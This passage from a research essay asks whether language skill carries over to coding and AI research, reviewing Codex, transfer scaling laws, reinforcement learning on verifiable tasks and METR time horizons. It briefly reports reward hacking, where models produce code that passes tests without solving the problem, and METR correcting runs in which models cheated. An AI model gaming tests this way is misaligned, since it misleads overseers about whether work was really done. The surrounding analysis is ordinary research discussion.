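Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this research to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, which first appeared in early 2023. They distinguished two kinds of competence. Formal competence is getting the language right, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and some idea of what other people are thinking. In people, formal competence depends on the language areas, while functional competence also draws on many other parts of the brain.

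They judged that the models of the time were close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, but patchy in functional competence. They also warned against assuming that anything good at language must be good at thought, an easy mistake because until recently the only fluent speakers anyone met were people, who can usually think as well. They expected that functional competence would take more than predicting words in ever more text, and that developers might have to train models for particular skills or connect them to separate tools.

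Models have become far better at code and mathematics since then, so the verdict is out of date. The expectation has held up better. Developers have added training on tasks with checkable answers and connected models to other software. They would have had less reason to do this if fluency had been enough.

The distinction also shows an ambiguity in the gateway argument. If language competence means only formal competence, the claim that it carries over to research is false for people and doubtful for machines. If it includes functional competence, the claim is nearly true by definition, since nobody can write relevantly about a puzzling experiment without reasoning about it. The argument can look stronger than it is when someone uses models' fluent prose, which is evidence of formal competence, to support conclusions that require functional competence.

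None of this limits what a machine can learn from text. A language model need not have separate parts for language and reasoning just because the brain does. Its training favours whatever improves its predictions, and that can include reasoning. Kean and colleagues leave open whether language and logic are separate in the brain because the two tasks make different demands or because of how humans happened to evolve. They suggest that experiments with neural networks could help settle the question.

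The philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws almost the opposite lesson from AI in *Language and Thought* (2024). He argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language, and that systems for playing games or processing images have no comparable ability. He takes this as evidence that language is a useful medium for thought, at least in current AI, but leaves open how much human thought depends on it. Another possible explanation is that people put their reasoning into text and not into photographs. Models would then learn to reason from text because of the reasoning people wrote down, and the medium itself would matter less.

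The studies of people rule out a general law that fluency brings reasoning, because that law fails in people. They are also a reason to test models on the work itself instead of judging them by how they write. The scans show which parts of an adult's brain do a task, but they can't show how much of the skill came from reading or conversation. Fedorenko and colleagues think language changed our species mainly by letting people pass on what they knew. A model that learns from text benefits from that knowledge too, whether or not people think in words.

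### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Text conveys only the knowledge people have put into it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Riders balance by steering into a fall, but few could state this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Tacit knowledge is know-how of this kind, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot.

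The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists relied on tacit knowledge in the laboratory. In the early 1970s, several British laboratories were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Canadian researchers had already published accounts of one. Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success. Advice from people who knew the literature but had never built the laser was not enough.

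Collins later described one of the causes. A particular wire had to be short, and at first nobody knew this, not even people whose lasers worked. Someone who closely copied a working laser would copy the short wire too, but someone who worked from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show wire lengths, might use a longer one and build a laser that failed.

In later work, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. Some of it depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle, and some comes only from living in a society, like knowing how close to stand to a stranger. But people could write down a lot of it and haven't, because it is secret, because they assume everyone knows it, or because, as with the wire, they haven't noticed that it matters. AI research requires hardly any bodily skill. Much of its tacit knowledge seems to be the kind that people could write down, such as failed experiments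 that colleagues mention only over lunch, or the details of large training runs that Owen found missing from models' training data.

AI research also differs from laser-building in that its main product can be copied perfectly. A researcher who downloads another team's code gets the equivalent of a working laser with the short wire already in place, even if neither team knows which settings matter. Public code therefore contains much know-how that nobody has explained, and the discussions around it often give the reasons for a change. Some records of large training runs are also public. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of the team that trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months, and the logbook records what the engineers tried.

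This answers only part of the objection. The leading companies keep most of their current code and logs private. Finished code also rarely shows what people tried and dropped, so a model can learn from it that a setting works without learning when to change it.

### Talking like a physicist

Collins spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations or build their detectors, but he learned to follow their technical conversations and join in. He and Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist, called this interactional expertise, meaning that someone has mastered a field's language but can't do its work. They called the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

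Collins tested himself in 2006 with a version of Turing's imitation game, in which judges try to tell hidden participants apart by their written answers. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field, and another answered them, as did Collins. Nine gravitational-wave physicists then compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

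The test was short, and questions that required calculation would probably have given Collins away. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the idea that anyone who can talk like an expert can do an expert's research. Language models learn from far more of a field's talk than Collins could have heard, so they could plausibly sound like experts well before they can do that research.

But the gap between discussing the field and working in it is narrower in AI research than in physics. Collins lacked the mathematics and the skill with equipment that physics requires. A well-read outsider to AI research mostly lacks the ability to write and run code, which models have, though how much of that ability comes from prose is a separate question. Interactional expertise is also useful in itself. Collins and Evans pointed out that managers and peer reviewers rely on it when they judge work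 they could not do themselves. Choosing which of ten proposed experiments should get the computing time is a similar task. However, managers and reviewers in science have usually done research in some field and seen promising ideas fail, and part of their judgement may come from that experience.

### Does text carry enough about the world?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text contains too little about the world for a machine to become intelligent by reading it. In *AI And The Limits Of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence, because much of what people know never takes the form of words.

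In 2024 he put numbers on the argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model at the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token, so the child has taken in roughly 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun wants AI systems to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, and to build a "world model" that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it.

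The comparison assumes that a byte of video is worth as much as a byte of text. Rothschild points out that 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. Text leaves out nearly everything a camera would record and keeps the facts people care about. Rothschild thinks this compression is why developers can use text to train a system to reason about almost any subject, while the same methods do much worse with video.

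The missing detail matters more for some jobs than for others. A robot that folds laundry needs to know how cloth moves, and it can't learn enough about that from written descriptions. An AI researcher needs to know how neural networks behave during training, and most of the evidence is already on a computer as code, settings and measurements. LeCun's argument therefore helps to explain why robots are behind, but it weakens the gateway argument less than it weakens claims about human-level intelligence in general. His idea of a world model is still relevant, because researchers also have to predict the effect of a change.

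### Predicting how an experiment turns out

Ziming Liu, who studies neural networks as a physicist would, makes this argument about research itself in *AI4AI needs its own "world model"* (2026). "AI4AI" is his name for using AI to improve AI. He accepts that agents can already produce average papers with little help, but he doesn't think language is enough for AI4AI at this stage. He argues that an automated researcher also needs a model that predicts the results of experiments, such as how the training curve will change if the learning rate doubles. Liu thinks top researchers have a model like this in their heads and often know roughly what a run will look like before it starts. The senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story, who could predict the results of an intern's experiments, had the same ability.

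Liu believes that people can eventually express everything in language, including this intuition, but that a science needs a long time to develop the right language for its subject. Physics took centuries, and only about three years had passed since ChatGPT's release. If he is right, part of the know-how in AI research is tacit because the concepts for describing it don't exist yet, and better record-keeping alone would not capture it.

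He also thinks people are poorly trained in this skill. A productive researcher might run three to five experiments a day, nearly all in one subfield, and often gets only one attempt at a large run. Liu once argued with a friend in computer vision who had seen a certain trick improve performance every time. Liu suspected it might make language models worse, and it did when his friend tried it on language tasks.

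To address this, Liu proposes generating many toy models, which are simplified networks that take little compute to train, and using results from experiments on them as training data. He is exploring a set-up in which an agent picks a toy model at random, runs experiments and reports anything interesting. Liu then interprets the results and suggests where to look next. Results from toy models may not hold for large ones. Liu acknowledges that synthetic data in general has this problem, and it is serious here because researchers most need to predict the large runs.

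His argument works well against a model that has only read about experiments, but less well against current agents, which can write an experiment, run it, look at the results and try again. Liu's own remedy relies on such an agent. Developers can also train agents on the results of their experiments. The settings and results are numbers in a file, which a language model can read, and predicting a result is a verifiable task, since a program can compare the predicted curve with the real one. Developers already know how to train models on verifiable tasks, so this part of research judgement may be easier to teach than people assume.

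Choosing a question worth asking is harder to teach this way, because no program can check the choice. The agents in the Princeton study could run experiments and still got stuck, so that ability doesn't automatically bring the rest of research judgement. Toy models are a cheap way to practise prediction, but a model learning to predict how large runs behave needs results from large runs, and few organisations outside the leading AI companies can afford many of those.

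## Training experiments: does skill with prose carry over to code?

Training experiments can show how a model learns to program because researchers control its training data. They can compare a model trained only on code with one trained on prose and then code. Prose and code could be related in three ways. A model might never program well without learning language first. Language could instead give it a head start, saving data and training time but making little difference to its final skill. Or prose and code could merely share a format, so that the same training method works on both but learning one doesn't help with the other.

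### Code as predictable text

Researchers were fitting language models to code a decade before ChatGPT. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) conjectured that the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, even though programming languages allow extremely complex ones. If so, the statistical methods used in speech recognition and translation should also work on code.

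They measured predictability by cross-entropy, which is a model's average surprise per token:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Cross-entropy is the training penalty, −log p, averaged over the text and measured in bits. A cross-entropy of 8 bits means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, while 2 bits corresponds to a choice among four.

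Their models counted how often each token followed the few tokens before it. On English texts and books, a model that ignored the preceding tokens scored about 10 bits, and one that used the previous nine scored just under 8. On ten Java projects with the comments removed, some scores fell below 2 bits.

Java's strict grammar alone doesn't explain this, because a model trained on one project always did worse at predicting the others. The models had also learned the names and habits particular to each project. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because brackets and keywords are very easy to predict, and the English that programmers write about their work is about as repetitive as their code. Still, modern neural networks show a similar gap. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally had a lower prediction penalty on code than on prose,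 across a broad range of model sizes and amounts of data.

When code is predictable, a next-token predictor can put high probability on the right token, so it will often finish a line as the programmer would have. Hindle and colleagues built a tool that suggested the next token in a Java editor, and imagined a model so good that people could do most of their programming by pressing the tab key. But one wrong token can break a program, so low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee code that works.

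Hindle and colleagues trained separate models on English and on Java, so neither model could apply what it learned from one language to the other. Their result shows only that prose and code share a format, not that skill with one transfers to the other.

### Codex

In 2021 OpenAI published an experiment that did combine the two. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could write simple programs although nobody had specifically trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened when they fine-tuned such models on code, which means training an existing model further on more specific data. They used 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and called the result Codex.

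To test it, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs and describes in English what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the function, and a program runs an average of 7.7 tests on it. The solution counts only if it passes them all.

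The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so the researchers generated n = 200 solutions per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen solutions all fail. If 20 of the 200 solutions to a problem pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%, so a model can look unreliable on one attempt but quite capable on ten.

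GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), solved 28.8% on one attempt and about 70% within 100 attempts. A version of Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, so a small model trained on code did better than a prose model 40 times its size. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and training data that included 8% code, solved about 11%. Extra training on correct standalone functions, which were closer to the test problems, raised the largest Codex's score to 37.7%.

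Models that started from GPT, which had been trained on prose, learned to code faster than models that started untrained, but ended up no better. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the training on prose to help because the problems are in English. They suggested that the code dataset might have been so large that the earlier training no longer mattered. They kept starting from GPT because those models learned faster.

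This is probably the most direct evidence against treating prose as a foundation for code, but it has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues reported the comparison in a couple of sentences, without figures, and the models trained from scratch still learned some English from the comments and descriptions in Python files. So the experiment suggests that separate training on prose was unnecessary, but it leaves open whether a model could have learned to code without any English.

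Starting from a prose model also didn't make Codex good at following complicated requests. When the researchers chained simple instructions, such as converting a text to lower case and then removing every third character, each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two or three. By contrast, a person who can follow two such instructions can usually follow five.

### What prose is worth in Python

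Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the head start. They trained some models only on Python, and others on prose first and then on Python. They then asked how much more Python a model without the prose would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

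T = k × F^α × N^β

T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from prose to Python, the constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python:

T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters

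According to the formula, the model's earlier training on prose was equivalent to more than 450 times the Python it received. The researchers measured a figure nearer 1,000 times in this case, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

Now suppose the same model gets 100 times as much Python, or 30 million characters. Because α is so small, T only slightly more than doubles, to about 330 million. The prose is now worth about 11 times the Python. Dividing the formula by F shows why:

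T / F = k × N^β / F^(1 − α)

The formula divides by the amount of code raised to the power of 0.82, so the relative benefit of prose falls almost as fast as the amount of code grows. With plenty of code, training on prose first even harmed small models, which never matched those trained only on Python, however much Python they got. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if the earlier training had set the network in a way that later training could not fully undo.

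The apparent transfer from prose to code might have come from Python hidden in the prose. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount needed to explain the results. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original benefit came from prose.

The formula also helps to explain the Codex result. For a model the size of the largest GPT-3, the researchers estimated that training on prose helped as much as training on about 370 million characters of Python. Codex was trained on about 159 billion characters, over 400 times as many, so the benefit from prose would hardly show by the end. The estimate is speculative because it applies the formula to a model about 100 times larger than any they had tested.

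Code in languages other than Python helped more than prose did, but less than the researchers expected. When such code made up half of the earlier training data, the estimated head start grew roughly tenfold. The researchers concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on similar data.

Training on more prose would not necessarily make up for a lack of code. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a formula with a "transfer gap", the part of the penalty for training on a different kind of data that remains even with unlimited amounts of that data. If such a gap exists, a model has to learn part of a new kind of work from examples of that work.

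### Mixing prose with code

Those models were trained on prose first and code afterwards, but developers usually mix the two. Luo and colleagues trained 117 models of up to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone, then repeated the whole set with 30% prose and again with 70%. Among models trained on the same amount of code, a moderate amount of prose helped when code and computing power were scarce. As both increased, the benefit disappeared, and eventually prose made the models worse at predicting code.

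Luo and colleagues also found that code requires an unusually large amount of data. At one large computing budget, a model trained on 150 tokens of code per parameter beat one trained on 20, the ratio that researchers recommend for prose. They attribute this to repetition in code, which means a model has to train on a lot of it to see anything new. Good code is also limited, so a very large model could run short of it. Prose would then become useful again, because transfer helps most when code is scarce. None of these experiments was large enough to test whether this holds for the leading models.

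Luo and colleagues measured how well models predict code. Coding tests come closer to measuring whether a program does what somebody asked for. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with the share of code ranging from none to all. The model trained without code scored zero on coding tests, including HumanEval. Scores rose steadily with the share of code, and the model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code. The models were small, with 470 million parameters, and each token of prose took the place of a token of code, but prose was still clearly no substitute for code.

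Whether prose helps also depends on the task. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) retrained several older kinds of code model under the same conditions. Adding prose made them worse at completing code but was important for summarising code in words. Even for writing code from an English description, the best model in one major family had used no prose in its earlier training.

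### From code back to reasoning in prose

Some of the same experiments tested transfer in the opposite direction, from code to prose. Developers had long included code in the training data of models not meant for programming because they believed it improved general reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues tested this belief with 64 training runs. They trained one model only on prose, and another on equal amounts of prose and code and then mostly on prose. The second model scored 8.2% higher in relative terms on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language and did 4.2% better on factual questions.

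Too much code reversed the gain. When the researchers varied the share of code from the start of training, reasoning was best at 25% code, 3.4% better than with none. A model trained only on code did 18.3% worse at reasoning than one trained only on prose. Knowledge of facts declined sooner, falling by 31% at 75% code, as one would expect from a model trained on less text about the world.

The benefits are also uneven. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that pretraining on more code improved performance on tasks that require combining known parts in new ways. But across a broad set of tasks, it increased the spread of results and raised scores on the quarter of tasks where models did best, a narrower effect than a general improvement in reasoning.

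A larger experiment now contradicts the simple version of the claim. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) took a collection of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code, meaning programs without comments, from text that mixes code with explanation. They trained all their models on the mixed text but left the pure code out of some, replacing it with more of everything else. The models trained with pure code were far better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. The loss was small on easy problems and large on hard ones, at 47% on a set of olympiad questions.

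Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies credited code with an effect that came from the text around it. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web pages and other formatted documents as code, and these contain a lot of ordinary knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that code damages reasoning, because removing the code left room for more mathematics, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

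Training on reasoning written out in steps seems to carry over between code and other subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that mathematical text improved scores in programming contests, by 37% on one test, but lowered scores on some simpler coding tasks. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding varied examples of reasoning to pretraining improved mathematics scores by 28.4% and code scores by 9%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tested the opposite direction by training a model on worked solutions to coding problems. The model's score rose from 77.8% to 95.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 41.8% to 62.5% on difficult science questions.

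This gives the gateway argument some support, though the evidence is stronger for explanation than for fluency. Worked solutions are written in language, and training on them improves a model's performance on other kinds of work. Most prose contains no such reasoning, so a model could learn to write beautifully from novels and letters without learning much that would help it program.

### Practice on verifiable tasks

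Reading is only part of how models learn to code. They also practise on verifiable tasks through reinforcement learning, which needs no example solutions. The method spread widely after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model called R1, released in January 2025. For code, it usually works like this:

1. Developers collect problems along with tests that a program can run.
2. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
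3. A program runs the tests and gives each solution a reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a solution gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
4. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that the tokens in better solutions become more probable and those in worse solutions less probable.
5. The cycle repeats with more problems.

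If two of eight solutions pass, for example, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful solutions had in common. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. Earlier training therefore matters a great deal, because a model that never succeeds can't improve this way.

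Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding partial success. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), models wrote programs along with proofs that the programs were correct, and a checker counted how many parts of each proof were valid. Rewarding models based on that count led to a success rate of 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for all-or-nothing rewards. Training a model to imitate finished proofs made it worse, apparently because finished proofs don't show what to try when an attempt fails, which the other models learned through practice.

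The method depends on the quality of its tests. *TritonRL* (2025) warns of reward hacking, in which a model produces code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Tests often miss unusual cases, and training reinforces any solution that passes.

### New skill or better aim

Practice through reinforcement learning clearly improves scores, but researchers disagree about whether it adds ability or only makes a model use what it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. This happened in mathematics, coding and tasks with images.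 The researchers concluded that the original models could already produce the solutions, and that practice made those solutions more likely while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

Practice does more than bring out coding skill that models already have from text. A solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is of little use to a programmer, who has to find it among the failures. Making it turn up nearly every time is a large practical improvement, even if the model could occasionally produce it before. The coding models in this comparison had also had some training beyond pretraining, so it can't show how much of their skill came from reading alone.

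Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that practice can add ability, but only on problems at the edge of what a model can already do. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 steps. More practice on those made the models more reliable but didn't increase what they could solve in 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, let them solve more, even among problems with up to 20 steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that practice can give a model new abilities if the problems come in a suitable order.

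The same study tested whether skill would carry over to a new setting with the same arithmetic, for instance from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. Practice established the skill in the new setting when that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up 0.1% or none. General skill with the arithmetic could not replace this small amount of direct experience.

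*CodeReasoner* (2025) trained models to work out what a program does when it runs. Reinforcement learning alone brought small, unstable gains because the models had learned too little about how programs run. After they learned this from examples, reinforcement learning improved them substantially.

### How much comes from practice

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026) trained open models to fix problems in real software, first by imitating successful solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Both papers give separate scores for these stages.

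| Experiment | Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | SWE-bench Verified, problems kept out of training | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | SWE-bench Pro | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| *SWE-Master*, 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| *SWE-Master*, 32 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | – | 57.8% | 61.4% |

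Reinforcement learning added about 4 to 8 percentage points in each case, so most of the final score came from earlier stages of training. On SWE-bench Pro, imitation contributed the largest part. The earlier stages included code as well as prose. The larger *SWE-Master* model, for instance, started from a model its developer had already specialised in code.

More suitable training text can help a model more than practice through reinforcement learning. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) added a stage called mid-training, in which a model continues to predict the next token, now in records of how programmers and agents find files, edit them and run tests. A model with 72 billion parameters, trained with that stage and imitation but no reinforcement learning, solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified. Kimi-Dev, which started from the same model and did use reinforcement learning, solved 48.6%. The two also differed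 in other ways, so mid-training may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that models can learn a good deal of research engineering from text that records how the work was done as well as the finished code.

Practice may matter more as training goes on. In *SWE-growth* (2026), imitation and reinforcement learning worked best together in the first round. By the second round, reinforcement learning alone came close to the combination, while imitation alone fell behind. If this pattern continues over many rounds, practice could contribute much more to the leading companies' models than to these open models. The companies don't publish the figures needed to check this, so Salvaggio could be right that practice explains much of the recent improvement in their models' coding.

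### Foundation, head start or shared format

Training on prose seems to give models a head start in writing code rather than a foundation they need. In these experiments, models that skipped prose caught up once they had trained on enough code. But the head start that Hernandez and colleagues measured is too large for prose and code to share only a format.

The head start may not depend on language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models trained first on patterns from a simulated grid, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The patterns contain no words or meanings, yet 164 million tokens of them prepared a model for later training better than 1.6 billion tokens of prose did. The effects on reasoning and coding tests were modest, and the models were small. Still, prose may help a coding model partly by giving it practice at tracking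 structure over a long sequence, which other data can also provide.

Language is harder to replace when a model has to follow a person's instructions. HumanEval's problems are in English, and so are most requests to coding agents. None of the experiments here removed all the English from a model's training and then gave it an English request, but such a model would probably fail. A coding model needs some English to understand the request, though the comments and descriptions in code may supply much of it.

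The third premise of the gateway argument, that language competence carries over to code and research, is therefore only partly right about code. Models became good programmers mainly because developers trained them on code and then had them practise. The argument's conclusion still holds for coding, since the companies that trained models on language also gave the same models this training in code. But there is less reason to expect that competence with language will extend by itself to the next kind of work.

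None of these experiments trained or tested research judgement. The transfer formula suggests that skills learned elsewhere matter most where direct examples are scarce, and records of good research decisions are much scarcer than code. Prose and code could therefore provide a large share of whatever research judgement a model has, but that may still not be enough. By the formula's estimate, training on prose helped the GPT-3 model that Chen and colleagues tested as much as roughly 130 million characters of Python would have, yet the model solved none of the HumanEval problems.

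## Benchmarks: which kinds of work models mastered first

The second premise of the gateway argument is that models became competent at language before other kinds of work. Testing it requires a common measure for work as different as coding and driving, because a score of 60% may mean very different things on different tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

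### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
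3. The model, working as an agent, attempts each task six times.
4. METR looks for runs in which the model cheated, corrects their scores, and fits a curve that relates success to task length.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a 35% chance at a four-hour task and an 86% chance at a 15-minute one. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

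A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's odds of success also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

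The professionals also start each task without background on the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### From two seconds to a working week

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about two hours for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 came between o3 and Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

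On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

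The exact figures are uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Faisal adds that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for error in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

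Equal steps on METR's chart also need not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length hardly made tasks harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in software is solid, but a horizon is a rough figure.

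### The same measure in other domains

All of METR's own tasks involve software or research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same kind of curve to published scores on other benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Kind of work | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | How fast it was growing |
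|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software. If both keep doubling at the same rate, computer use will reach each level about two years after software, and the ratio between them will stay at fifty. Driving was falling further behind, because software horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, while Tesla's figure grew by about half.

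The comparison supports the second premise up to a point. The leading group consisted of work that people do in words, symbols and code, but some results don't fit a simple division between text and everything else. Questions about videos require a model to see, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 67.4% of them correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR couldn't calculate a horizon for these questions because longer videos were barely harder than short ones. This is probably because a question about a long video may still need only a few facts from it.

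WebArena, a test of using websites, is an exception in the other direction. Models can read the underlying structure of its pages as text, but they did about as badly as on OSWorld, where they work from pictures of the screen. In the OSWorld paper, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't explain the WebArena results, so part of the difficulty was probably in acting through an interface, whatever form the input took.

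METR rightly described any single result as noisy. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison, and METR estimated the human times for the mathematics contest from how long test-takers should spend on each question. The comparison could include only domains that already had benchmarks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in those benchmarks. If researchers mostly build tests for work that AI can partly do, the comparison has the same selection problem that Narayanan raised about Moravec's paradox.

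### Work that depends less on text

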